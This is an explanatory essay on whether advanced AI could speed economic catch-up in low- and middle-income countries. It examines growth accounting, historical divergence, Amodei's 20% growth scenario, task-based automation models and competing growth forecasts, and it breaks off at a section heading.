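# Advanced AI and Economic Development in the Global South

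## Income gaps between countries and how they have closed before

The Global South is a common name for the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The World Bank's World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), puts the population of all low- and middle-income countries at about 6.8 billion. Some AI developers and economists think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI), combined with cheap energy from fusion or solar power, could raise living standards in these countries within a decade or two. Others think the gains will arrive late, go mainly to whoever owns the machines, or be blocked by weak power grids and governments. The income gap between these countries and rich ones took centuries to open, and only a few countries have ever closed it.

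### What economists measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) per head, the value of everything a country produces in a year divided by its population, is a rough measure of average income. Comparing it across countries requires choosing an exchange rate. Market rates show what an Indian salary would buy abroad. Purchasing-power parity adjusts for differences in local prices, such as a haircut costing much less in Delhi than in New York, and so makes poor countries look less poor. Ratios calculated by the two methods aren't comparable. World Bank forecasts for 2026, which BusinessDay reported, put average income in developing economies at 12% of the level in advanced ones.

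Economists usually account for differences in output per worker between countries by writing output as Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is the stock of machines, buildings and other capital, L is labour, and α is capital's share of income, often about a third. A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain, and so a measure of how well a country uses them. Growth in output per worker is then the growth of A plus α times the growth of capital per worker. If capital per worker rises by 9% a year and α is a third, that adds 3 percentage points to growth. Each extra machine per worker adds less than the last, so in the long run only increases in A can sustain growth. *What will AI do to global inequality*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that applies trade theory to AI, attributes roughly half of the income differences between countries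 to workers' skills and a similar share to productivity, though economists have long disagreed about the split.

Catch-up growth occurs when a poorer country grows faster than the leading economies, which are the first to produce and use new technology. Today the leading economies are chiefly the United States and, for AI, China, which is still a middle-income country and so belongs to both groups. Excluding China, low- and middle-income countries have 5.4 billion people and an average income of about $4,200, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving.

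Transformative AI is AI that can do enough of the economy's work to raise growth in the leading economies well above its historical rate. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the extreme case, in which AI automates essentially all work. They conclude that automating production alone would sharply raise growth and shrink labour's share of income.

Saying that AI will "help" poor countries can mean that their incomes will rise or that they will catch up with rich countries, and the first can happen without the second. If average income doubles from $1,000 to $2,000 in a poor country while it triples from $25,000 to $75,000 in a rich one, people in the poor country are better off, but the gap widens from 25-fold to 37.5-fold. *What will AI do to global inequality* presents a trade model in which poor countries probably grow richer but fall further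 behind.

Health and schooling can also improve without a rise in income. The World Bank describes a text-message tutoring service in Ghana that delivered nearly a full year of mathematics learning for as little as $5 a student. Spending that small adds almost nothing to GDP, and any effect on earnings will come only once the students start work. The students may still gain a lot, but that is little evidence of whether Ghana is catching up with richer countries in income.

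### How the gap opened

In 1800, GDP per head in Mali was roughly a fifth of Britain's. Today it is roughly a twenty-fifth, on Coefficient Giving's figures. According to the World Bank, Britain was about four times richer per person than India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times richer by the end of the twentieth century. Small differences in annual growth can produce gaps this large over time. Mali went from a fifth to a twenty-fifth of Britain's level by growing an average of about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly for some 225 years.

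The income gap between Britain and India is older than the steam engine, so steam power cannot be its only cause. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, in *India and the great divergence*, estimate that Indian GDP per head was over 60% of the British level in 1600 and under 15% by 1871. In an interview reposted by DeLong (2026) in *The Big Picture*, Broadberry and Gupta describe how they recovered day wages from old bills and receipts, then calculated how much food those wages would buy. By 1750, before the factories and before the East India Company took power in Bengal, Indian real wages were less than half of British ones.

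Gupta had expected the records to show that colonialism drove the decline, but now attributes it mainly to farm productivity, which fell from the 1650s. Gupta still calls British rule a story of extraction, and crop yields in its last decades were lower than in 1600.

The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) describes a world in 1800 with "almost no income gap" between regions, where life expectancy was below 40 and literacy rarely exceeded 12%. The income claim is hard to reconcile with the figures above, which make Britain four or five times richer than India or Mali, even allowing that a regional average would hide some of Britain's lead. Life expectancy is now well above 40 in every country, including Mali, although Mali's income has collapsed relative to Britain's.

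Historians still argue over why Britain pulled ahead. Gupta points to the state's power to tax. In the early 1800s, a Chinese worker needed about two days' labour to pay the year's taxes and a British worker needed 17 to 20, so British governments had far more to spend. Gupta also thinks caste slowed the spread of new techniques in India. Broadberry expects some agreement on the immediate causes but much less on the deeper ones, because nobody has a good framework for comparing them.

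If states, farms and trades had already diverged before the machines came, access to a new technology may not be enough to close the income gap between countries.

### How a few countries closed it

A country that starts growing late can still narrow the income gap, as Japan did with Britain. Between 1600 and 1975, average income rose 17-fold in Japan and 11-fold in Britain, according to CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits*. In China it rose by little more than a third over the same period.

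The countries that caught up mostly did so in the same way, which *We may miss the sweatshops*, an essay in the magazine The Argument, traces back to Britain's textile mills. A poor country has cheap labour and little else, so it starts by making clothes, which takes simple machines and many workers. The pay is dismal by rich-country standards but better than subsistence farming. Because the customers are abroad, the factories can keep growing long after a poor home market would have run out of buyers, and they earn the foreign currency to buy machines the country cannot yet build.

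The next stage depends on saving. In a comment published by Coefficient Giving, Rasmus Andersen says the successful countries used low wages to enter export industries, then reinvested the earnings in physical capital. Andersen thinks foreign investment generally came later. Workers with more machines produce more, managers and engineers learn on the job, and firms move on to products that are harder to make. As wages rise, garment production eventually moves to countries where labor is cheaper.

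In the growth accounting, reinvesting profits raises K and copying foreign methods raises A, and a country can do both at once for a few decades. Countries that started later also caught up faster, China faster than South Korea and South Korea faster than Japan, because each could import equipment and know-how that its predecessors had to work out themselves. China's average income is still far below Western Europe's, but in the interview that DeLong reposted, Broadberry says the gap has "basically vanished" for Beijing and Shanghai.

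How many other countries could follow is disputed. A handful of Gulf states got rich on oil instead, but countries without oil can't do the same. AlphaGalileo's *Global North-South income gap has widened dramatically*, a research news item, describes a study that casts doubt on the idea that there is a path to follow. Since 1980 the International Monetary Fund has moved 18 relatively small states into its "advanced" group, among them South Korea, Taiwan, Greece and Portugal, and the study attributes their rise to exceptional geopolitical ties. This has some merit, since South Korea and Taiwan did have powerful allies. But China, which is not on the list, relied on much the same export strategy without a patron, so geopolitics can't be the whole explanation. A newer worry is that factories full of robots will not need cheap labour.

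### Convergence since the 1990s, and the stall

Textbook growth theory predicts that poor countries will grow faster than rich ones, because the first machines in an economy add more output than later ones. For a long time the prediction failed. The ratio of incomes between the richest and poorest countries rose fivefold from 1870 to 1990, according to earlier work by Lant Pritchett cited in *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021).

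Economists test for catch-up by comparing countries' growth rates with their starting incomes. They call it unconditional convergence when poorer countries grow faster on average, without adjusting for schooling, policy or any other differences. Kremer and colleagues found incomes diverging at 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995, and converging at 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, found the same shift from divergence to convergence in three separate data sets and dated it to the mid-1990s. India is their leading example. At purchasing-power parity, American income per head was 17 times India's in 1950, nearly 30 times in 1990 and 9 times in 2017.

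The two teams differ somewhat on the cause. Patel and colleagues mainly credit faster growth and fewer economic disasters in poor countries. Average growth was negative in 42% of low-income countries in the 1980s, and in 16% in the 2000s and 2010s. Kremer's team also gives weight to slower growth in rich countries. It found that schooling, policies and institutions in poor countries became more like those in rich ones over the same years, though it does not claim to know which change caused which.

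Patel and colleagues calculate that, at the pace of 2000–2019, the average developing country would need about 170 years to close half the gap between its current income and its long-run level.

The trend in inequality between countries also depends heavily on how China and India are counted. Paul and Sumner, two development economists, measure it with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all incomes are equal) to 1 (one party has everything). With each country weighted by its population, inequality fell from about 0.68 in 1990 to 0.44 in 2015 and then levelled off. Without China and India, it rose from about 0.55 in 1990 to over 0.62 in 2024. When they counted every country equally, they found a modest fall until 2015, so a fair number of smaller countries must have been catching up while some populous ones fell behind.

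Kremer and colleagues warned in 2021 that convergence might prove temporary, and it has since faltered. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), published in June, projects nearly a decade of lost convergence for emerging and developing economies outside China and India, after a series of shocks since 2019 that includes the current energy crisis. According to the passage quoted by New Kerala (2026), their income relative to the advanced economies will not regain its pre-pandemic level until after 2028.

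Headline growth rates can hide a lack of catch-up in income per person. The World Bank forecasts 4.0% growth for sub-Saharan Africa in 2026 and 2.2% for the United States, but the region's population grows by around 2.5% a year, which leaves growth of about 1.5% per person, no better than the American figure. Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, wrote that "it is possible that this decade might already be lost" (quoted in Axios, *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity*, 2026). Gill is more hopeful about the 2030s, for reasons that include AI and clean energy (Fortune, 2026), but adds that AI could just as well widen the gap if poor countries lack what they need to use it.

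### The arithmetic of catching up

Small differences in growth rates compound. An income that grows at a rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. The last column below is for a country with 1/25 of a rich country's income per person, as Mali has relative to Britain, if the rich country grows at 2% a year throughout.

| Growth per head, per year | Years to double | Income after 20 years | Years to close a 25-fold gap |
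|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.5 times | never |
| 5% | 14 | 2.7 times | 111 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 6.7 times | 43 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 38 times | 20 |

With income per person growing at 5% a year, which is very good by historical standards, a country as poor as Mali would still take more than a century to catch up with a rich country growing at 2%. The ratio between their incomes would shrink throughout, but the gap in dollars would grow for almost 80 years because 2% of a large income is more than 5% of a small one. The dollar gap would start to narrow only once the rich country was less than 2.5 times as rich. China managed roughly 10% growth in its best decades. Only growth of 20%, the target in the most ambitious scenarios for AI, would let such a poor country catch up within a generation.

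The 2% growth assumed for the leading economies in the last column would also no longer hold with transformative AI. If AI raised their growth to 10% a year, a poor country also growing at 10% would stay 25 times poorer indefinitely, even though its own income would rise almost sevenfold in 20 years.

AI will narrow the gap only if several conditions are met. Growth in the leading economies has to speed up, so that there are new methods and machines to copy. Poor countries have to put AI to productive use without the long delays that held back earlier technologies. AI has to supply the expertise of the doctors, teachers and agronomists they are short of, and cheap electricity has to reach the clinics, farms and factories that would use it. Poor countries also need something to export even if robots take over garment sewing, and they need the capital to buy the new machines or a share in the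 income from them. Their governments have to be able to run the schools, courts, power grids and tax offices on which the rest depends.

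## The case for very fast growth in poor countries

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, describes a "dream scenario" in which the economies of the developing world grow by 20% a year. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The essay is about what could go right once "powerful AI" exists, meaning systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run as millions of copies, each much faster than a person. The 20% growth rate is a goal for the five to ten years after such systems arrive.

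### Amodei's dream scenario

Half of the growth would come from better economic decisions. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the last decades of the twentieth century. Amodei credits human planners who used a few policies, such as promoting exports and avoiding reliance on natural resources, and thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might do as well or better. The other half would come from technologies developed with AI's help, which would spread through markets, as mobile phones did across Africa without charity. Amodei's examples include energy technology, transport drones and building materials. Medicine would also add to growth, because people who no longer have malaria, AIDS or parasitic worms can do more work.

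The two halves of Amodei's 20% overlap. East Asia's 10% growth came from good decisions but also from machines and know-how that its factories imported from richer countries, and Amodei counts that kind of spread in the second half. A country that repeated East Asia's record would already be getting part of the second 10%. To reach 20%, it would need new technology to arrive far faster than it reached South Korea or China.

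It is also unclear whether a lack of advice is what holds poor countries back. The East Asian growth strategy has been in textbooks for decades, but few governments have managed to follow it. *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), a review by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, attributes much of East Asia's success to trust between officials and businesses. That trust took decades to build, and AI may not speed up the process.

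Amodei shares some of these doubts, and is less confident about growth than about inventing cures, because an economy depends so much on what people will agree to do. Corruption deepens poverty, which leads to more corruption. Some governments will not want an AI steering their economies, and automation could hurt countries that have not yet industrialised. He writes that this scenario is "not what happens by default".

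Amodei has since repeated the figure with fewer of these warnings. Early in 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recalled the earlier essay as suggesting that sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible, without limiting this to poor countries or calling it a dream. At a summit in New Delhi that February, Amodei wondered aloud whether AI could bring growth of around 10% to rich countries and "20 or 25%" to India, while admitting that this sounded absurd (Business Today, 2026). Even these rates would not close the gap quickly. Amodei puts GDP per head at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. If sub-Saharan Africa grew by 20% a year and the United States by 10%, Africa would need about 40 years to catch up, and longer after accounting for population growth.

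The same month, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that growth would come easily with powerful AI but that distributing the benefits would not. Patel said catch-up growth has worked because poor countries had underused labour, to which rich countries could bring capital and know-how. He asked what would replace this kind of growth in poor countries once labour is no longer the constraint. Amodei answered that philanthropy should play some part, but that growth is stronger when it comes from inside a country. His concrete suggestions were to build data centres in Africa and to start some of the new AI-driven drug companies in developing countries, where local people could supervise the AI. This is a thin plan for a continent of well over a billion people, because a data centre employs few people once it is running and a drug company can find supervisors for its AI almost anywhere.

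### What 20% growth would require

Amodei says that sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's level, which was about $13,000 per head when he wrote, in five to ten years. The 20% annual growth rate is for total GDP. With the region's population growing by 2.5% a year, an income per head of $2,000 would reach only $4,400 after five years and about $9,700 after ten. Income per head would itself have to grow by 20% a year to reach about $12,400 in ten years.

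Amodei also expects much of the rest of the developing world to pass today's American income level, but this doesn't follow. Ten years of 20% growth multiplies income by about six, so a country would have to start above $12,000 to reach $75,000. That starting income is nearly three times the average for low- and middle-income countries other than China.

The growth accounting in the previous section gives a way to check what such growth would need. For growth to stay steady, capital has to grow as fast as output. Take capital's share of income as 0.4, a little higher than the usual third because it tends to be larger in poor countries, and hold the workforce constant:

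20% = productivity growth + 0.4 × 20%

Productivity therefore has to grow by 12% a year. If the workforce grew by 2.5% a year, it would contribute 1.5 points (labour's share of 0.6 times 2.5%), and productivity would still have to grow by 10.5% a year.

The country must also build or import the machines and buildings. Suppose its capital stock is worth twice its annual GDP and 5% of it wears out each year. To replace what wears out and expand the stock by 20% a year, the country must invest an amount equal to 25% of the stock, or half of its GDP, every year.

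| GDP growth per year | Productivity growth needed | Investment needed, share of GDP | $2,000 a head after ten years, constant population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 20% | $3,300 |
| 10% | 6% | 30% | $5,200 |
| 20% | 12% | 50% | $12,400 |

No economy on record has come near 12% annual productivity growth for a decade. The most ambitious scenario in the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) assumes economies repeat the strongest ten-year productivity growth ever observed, which works out at about 2.7% a year worldwide. Investing half of GDP is closer to precedent, since China's investment rate peaked at around 45%, but African countries typically invest between a fifth and a quarter of GDP, and the rest would have to come from abroad.

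A country can make up for slower productivity growth by investing more, as the East Asian economies did, but GDP growth of 20% a year would require an unmanageable amount of investment. If productivity grew by 6% a year, capital would have to grow by 35% a year, and investment would take up 80% of GDP in the first year.

A few countries have grown faster than 20% a year for several years running, nearly all of them because of oil. Guyana, which has fewer than a million people, grew by about 40% a year on average from 2020 to 2024, after foreign companies began pumping oil off its coast. Equatorial Guinea had a similar boom from the late 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor. The fastest growth that any large country has sustained for decades without such a windfall is roughly 10% a year.

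The oil booms may be a better guide to an AI boom than East Asia is. The calculation above fixes capital's share at 0.4, which assumes that people still do most of the work. If machines did most of it, capital's share would rise. With a share of 0.8, growth of 20% would need productivity to grow by only 4% a year. This is probably the best argument that the dream scenario is possible. But investment would still have to be half of GDP unless the machines became much cheaper, and most of the income would go to whoever owned them, as with an oil rig.

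### Scarce expertise

Sven Smit of the consultancy McKinsey says incomes have risen sixfold over the past 100 years. Growth of 20% a year would achieve the same in ten years, so Amodei's scenario would literally fit a century of growth into a decade. The World Bank uses almost the same words to describe something more modest.

In the foreword to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), Indermit Gill writes that AI could help bring medical, legal, educational and farming services to billions of people who lack them, "doing in a decade what might otherwise take a century". The World Bank (2026) announced the report in August with the headline that AI could help developing countries achieve in a decade what might have taken a century. The headline is easy to mistake for a claim about income, but Gill is writing about services. According to the announcement, this progress depends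 on governments quickly closing gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions.

The reasoning behind the claim is sensible enough. Poor countries have too few doctors, agronomists, business advisers and capable officials, and training them can take generations. The World Bank describes three ways AI could ease the shortage. It can take over the most expert parts of a job, so that people with less training can do the rest. It can move a task to a different occupation, as when a nurse uses an AI tool to screen medical images that would otherwise wait for a specialist. It can also save existing experts time, for example by helping teachers plan lessons. Some of these uses have produced gains in trials, but the World Bank concedes that definitive evidence of faster growth, or of better services at scale, is hard to find.

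The World Bank estimates that AI could make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies. If AI made all of these workers 50% more productive, which is near the top of what studies of individual tasks have found, and their jobs produced 16.2% of output, GDP would rise by about 8%. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be double that because office jobs tend to pay better than farm work. Even then, it would be a one-off gain, smaller than one year of growth at Amodei's rate.

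Better teaching and health care would add more, but slowly. The World Bank's hopes for growth are therefore far lower than Amodei's. It expects emerging and developing economies to grow by 3.6% in 2026, according to Axios, and regards a return to their 2000s potential growth rate of 5.9% as ambitious. On the day Amodei spoke in New Delhi, the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth, in *A Global Vision for Indian AI* (2026).

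### Inventions that spread without AI

*Six takes on AI and global development* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that most of AI's long-run effect on poor countries will come through "derived products": cures, seeds, software and new energy sources such as fusion. If so, a country could gain a great deal from AI while hardly using it. A farmer can plant a better seed, for example, without owning a smartphone or knowing that AI helped to breed it. Tadepalli, a development economist who now works on AI safety, points out that electricity, computers and smartphones were all invented in rich countries and still spread to poor ones.

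Seeds show how this could work and where it could go wrong. Agricultural research is concentrated in the United States and on American crops and growing conditions. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2020) argued that research in rich countries may therefore not produce seeds that suit poor ones, which widens the gap between them. Tadepalli draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Research on poor countries' crops is usually too expensive to be worth doing, so a fall in its cost could make it worthwhile for the first time. Suppose a new variety of cassava would earn its breeder $10 million. Nobody will develop it at a cost of $50 million, but somebody might if AI cuts the cost to $5 million.

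So the disagreement is largely about how far the cost will fall, and AI can't cut all of it. Breeders can use a model to help choose which plants to cross, but each generation still takes months to grow, and they have to test the results in real fields.

For medicines, the obstacle is more often funding. Rethink Priorities estimates that tropical diseases that drug companies neglect make up roughly 12% of the world's disease burden but get less than 1% of research spending. Cheaper drug discovery will still favour diseases whose patients can pay unless governments or donors step in. Amodei hopes that some inventions will be so easy to deliver that this matters less. A single-dose malaria vaccine would be far simpler to deliver than drugs that patients must take each time they fall ill, and releasing mosquitoes that cannot carry malaria would not require reaching patients at all.

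### From invention to delivery

Vaccines can take decades to reach people in poor countries. American regulators licensed the first hepatitis B vaccine in 1981. It was expensive, and the World Health Organization (WHO) did not recommend it for all infants until 1992. Many poor countries added it to their routine programmes only after 2000, when governments and donors founded Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries. India did not extend it to the whole country until 2011, 30 years after the American licence.

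The malaria vaccines of the 2020s reached people much faster. The WHO recommended one of them, R21, in October 2023, and health workers in Côte d'Ivoire were giving it to children by July 2024. By the end of 2025, more than 20 African countries had started using R21 or its predecessor, RTS,S. Gavi was already in place to fund the vaccines, an Indian manufacturer could make R21 in bulk for under $4 a dose, and African children did not have to wait for richer customers to get doses first.

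But with malaria, the slow part was developing the vaccine. Scientists created RTS,S in 1987, and the WHO recommended it for wide use 34 years later. AI might have shortened that time, though much of it went on clinical trials and finding money for them. AI would have done very little to speed up vaccination against hepatitis B, because the vaccine already existed and poor countries could not afford it.

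Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. The malaria vaccines make this plausible for products that donors buy. But no equivalent of Gavi buys drones or building materials, and much of the second 10% in the dream scenario has to come from products like these. Better health also takes time to raise GDP. Treating a sick adult can raise output within months, but a baby vaccinated in 2026 will not start work until the 2040s.

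### The mobile phone comparison

Amodei's example of the mobile phone also works as an objection, because a technology can reach nearly everyone and improve their lives without making the economy grow fast. Phones, and later mobile internet, spread across Africa through ordinary markets, much as optimists expect AI's inventions to do. Yet sub-Saharan Africa's income per person is growing by only about 1.5% a year. Rethink Priorities makes the same point with M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone. M-Pesa reduced poverty and helped families get through bad times, but the evidence that it raised productivity across the economy is much weaker, since most people used it for payments and not to build up capital.

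Optimists can reply that phones carry only information and money. A farmer with a phone could find out the price of maize in the next town but still had the same maize to sell. AI could help develop a better maize plant, a cure for the farmer's malaria and a cheaper source of power. Mobile internet did not bring rapid growth to rich countries either, so there was less for poor countries to copy.

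This reply is fair and gives good reason to expect more from AI than from phones. It is strongest for seeds and single-dose vaccines, which need little local support. Most other products still need roads, electricity, trained staff and customers with money. Even very good seeds and vaccines would not raise productivity by 12% a year. Growth that fast would require construction, transport, manufacturing and government to improve at roughly the same rate, and these are the parts of a poor economy that phones changed least.

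## Forecasts of growth from AI

Estimates of what AI will add to economic growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to rates at which the world economy would double in under three years. Almost all are for the United States or the world as a whole, and the few for poor countries are among the lowest. Most of the economists who make these estimates describe the economy as a set of tasks that either people or machines do.

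### Why automation could speed up growth

In the task model, which Coefficient Giving calls the workhorse of research on automation, machines do a share f of all tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes, and people do the rest. Total output is

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

where K is capital and L is labour. The machines have to cover f of the tasks, so K/f is the capital available for each machine task, and L/(1−f) is likewise the labour available for each human task. In this model, f is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If workers earn 60% of income, as they do in the United States, f is about 0.4.

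Suppose a country invests a fixed share of its output while its workforce and technology stay the same. Doubling its capital stock, K, multiplies output by 2^f, where f is the share of tasks done by machines. If f is 0.3, twice as many machines produce only 23% more output, because the same number of people still do the other 70% of tasks. The country then has 23% more to invest but twice as many machines to maintain. Each round of investment expands the capital stock by a smaller percentage, until all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines and growth stops.

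If machines do everything, doubling the number of machines doubles output. The country can then invest twice as much, which is just enough to keep the larger stock of machines growing at the old rate. Growth can therefore continue indefinitely without new inventions.

The table shows what happens to a country that starts with capital worth two years of GDP, invests 30% of GDP every year and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year.

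| Share of tasks done by machines (f) | Extra output from doubling the machines | Growth at the start, per year | Growth after 20 years, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 9% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

At f = 0.9, diminishing returns still set in, but so slowly that growth stays high for decades. Under full automation, growth equals the investment rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation: 30% × 0.5 − 5% = 10%. To grow at 18%, this country would have to invest 46% of GDP or find machines that produce more for their cost.

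The table holds f constant. While f is rising, output gets a further boost each time a machine takes over a task it can do more cheaply than a person, because the displaced workers can move to tasks that still need people. That boost ends when f stops rising.

Automation could speed up research as well. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains ten thousand years of accelerating growth by a feedback loop in which more ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people began having fewer children as they grew richer, and since about 1900 income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% or so a year. If AI systems could do research, a richer economy could build more of them instead of raising more people, and the loop would start again. A curve that fits the historical data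 implies an infinitely large world economy by 2047, which is impossible, so the curve should not be extrapolated. Davidson concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain".

### Weak links

The formula above can overstate the effect of automation because it assumes that a task keeps its share of total spending however cheap it becomes. In practice, people often spend a smaller share of their income on things that have become cheap, so whatever is still expensive takes up more of the economy.

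In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Stanford economist Charles Jones calls tasks that hold back other tasks "weak links". Desktop computer users now have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. But he expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

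How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the economy replaces one task with another when their prices change. The simple formula has an elasticity of 1. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Suppose AI took over the tasks that now make up half of all spending and did them for free, while people did the rest. Output could rise without limit if the elasticity were 1, but could at most quadruple if it were 0.5, even after every displaced worker had moved to the remaining tasks. If quadrupling took 20 years, growth would average about 7% a year over that period and then fall back.

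Humans may always do some tasks, because people prefer it or the law requires it. Coefficient Giving's examples are yoga teaching, sport and the last steps of an application for American residency. Other tasks are bottlenecks only because nobody has yet built a machine to do them. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* criticises one model for assuming that innovation raises productivity equally on all tasks, when companies would have strong incentives to aim their research at the bottlenecks. This is a fair criticism of the models, though research can do little about legal requirements.

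The research group Epoch AI added obstacles to a model that predicts very fast growth. In one version, AI developers invest too little because others capture part of the benefit, investors doubt how much AI can automate, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the simulations still produced explosive growth around the point when AI could do all economically valuable work. Such obstacles may therefore do more to delay very fast growth than to prevent it, provided that AI can eventually do all of that work.

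### The forecasts compared

Forecasts from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest because they were based on much weaker AI. Davidson's report came out in 2021, before ChatGPT. In 2023, Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects this estimate and many others.

In 2024, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published the best-known estimate of economic growth under full automation. In their baseline scenario, machines take over all work within 20 years and growth settles at 18% a year. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies this estimate to the world economy, with annual growth rising linearly from 2% in 2026 to 18% in 2045. By then the economy would be more than six times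 its present size.

At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu estimated, also in 2024, that AI would raise productivity growth by only about 0.07 percentage points a year. Over ten years, with the extra investment that higher productivity would bring, this would make GDP about 1% larger. He judged that most of the tasks AI could affect were either worth little or beyond what AI could yet do reliably. His judgement about reliability is outdated because AI has improved a great deal. His expectation that businesses would be slow to adopt AI has been more accurate.

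*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) is the most thorough recent survey. It covered economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Participants spent eight hours on it on average. They forecast American growth both unconditionally and assuming "rapid" AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Robots in this scenario can help in any home or factory, and AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

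Assuming such machines exist, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in 2045–49, while superforecasters expected 4.0% and AI experts 5.3%. Without that assumption, economists expected 2.5%, close to the recent average. They gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and researchers at the Anthropic Institute, part of the company Amodei runs, modelled three scenarios for the United States up to 2030, without assigning probabilities to them. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is then unemployed, and labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%. When the researchers surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran the model on the median answers, the result came close to the middle scenario.

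The World Bank published three scenarios for world growth in June 2026. Its economists assume that productivity would grow by 0.8% a year without AI. In one scenario, AI adds 0.6 percentage points to that rate, the midpoint of published estimates, and in another it adds 1 point. The third assumes that AI matches the strongest decade on record, which would add about 1.9 points.

| Forecast | Period | What AI takes over | Result |
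|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | By 2100 | Nearly all production and research | World growth above 30% a year is plausible |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | About a decade | Part of office work | Adds 1.5 points a year |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | After 20 years | All work | 18% a year |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Ten years | A small share of tasks | GDP about 1% higher in total |
| Karger and colleagues, March 2026, rapid scenario | 2045–49 | AI is able to do most cognitive and physical work by 2030, but businesses may not use it | US growth of 3.5% to 5.3% a year |
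| World Bank, June 2026 | 2026–39 | Not specified | Adds 0.6, 1 or 1.9 points a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, September 2026 | By 2030 | Cognitive work only, almost half of it in the extreme case | US GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than without AI |

These figures aren't strictly comparable. Some forecasters model American GDP, while others model world output or productivity in a set of countries, as AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* points out in its own comparison. A forecast of 15% growth in a single year is also very different from one of 15% a year for decades. If AI took over only cognitive work, growth would probably slow again once that work was automated, unless robots then began to take over physical work.

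### Why the forecasts differ so much

Different assumptions about robots might explain most of the spread between forecasts. Coefficient Giving's central scenario borrows the 18% figure, and the essay states that this requires machines that can do almost any physical job, from cooking to construction. If AI can automate only cognitive work, f stops rising at a fairly low level and the boom ends early. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios at 2030 largely because they leave out robots.

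In the rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues, robots are as capable as almost anyone expects, yet the median economist still forecasts 3.5% growth. Korinek and Suh also assume machines that can do people's work, but their growth rate is about five times as high, mainly because the machines in their model actually do all of that work. Robots can't be the main explanation for the higher forecasts, since the extreme scenario reaches 15% growth, at least briefly, without any advance in robotics.

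Karger and colleagues found that respondents to their survey disagreed about growth mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The survey separated this from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, which Cunningham has argued is the main reason people disagree about growth. In the rapid scenario, economists' 80% range for growth ran from 1% to 7% a year, and some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%.

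In their written explanations, the economists mostly cited delays. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after people began using them. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that some economists doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth at all, because none ever has.

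The history of electricity is evidence that growth could be slow to rise, and 20 years is not long to rebuild an economy. But the forecasts for the rapid scenario look low if its assumptions are taken literally. Employers in high-wage countries would have a strong reason to buy robots that work as reliably as people and cost no more, and those robots could help build more robots. The economists who expect 3.5% growth in the late 2040s are allowing for obstacles that last two decades after such machines arrive. Laws and public opposition could keep growth that low, but slow factory construction alone probably couldn't.

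### How past forecasts have fared

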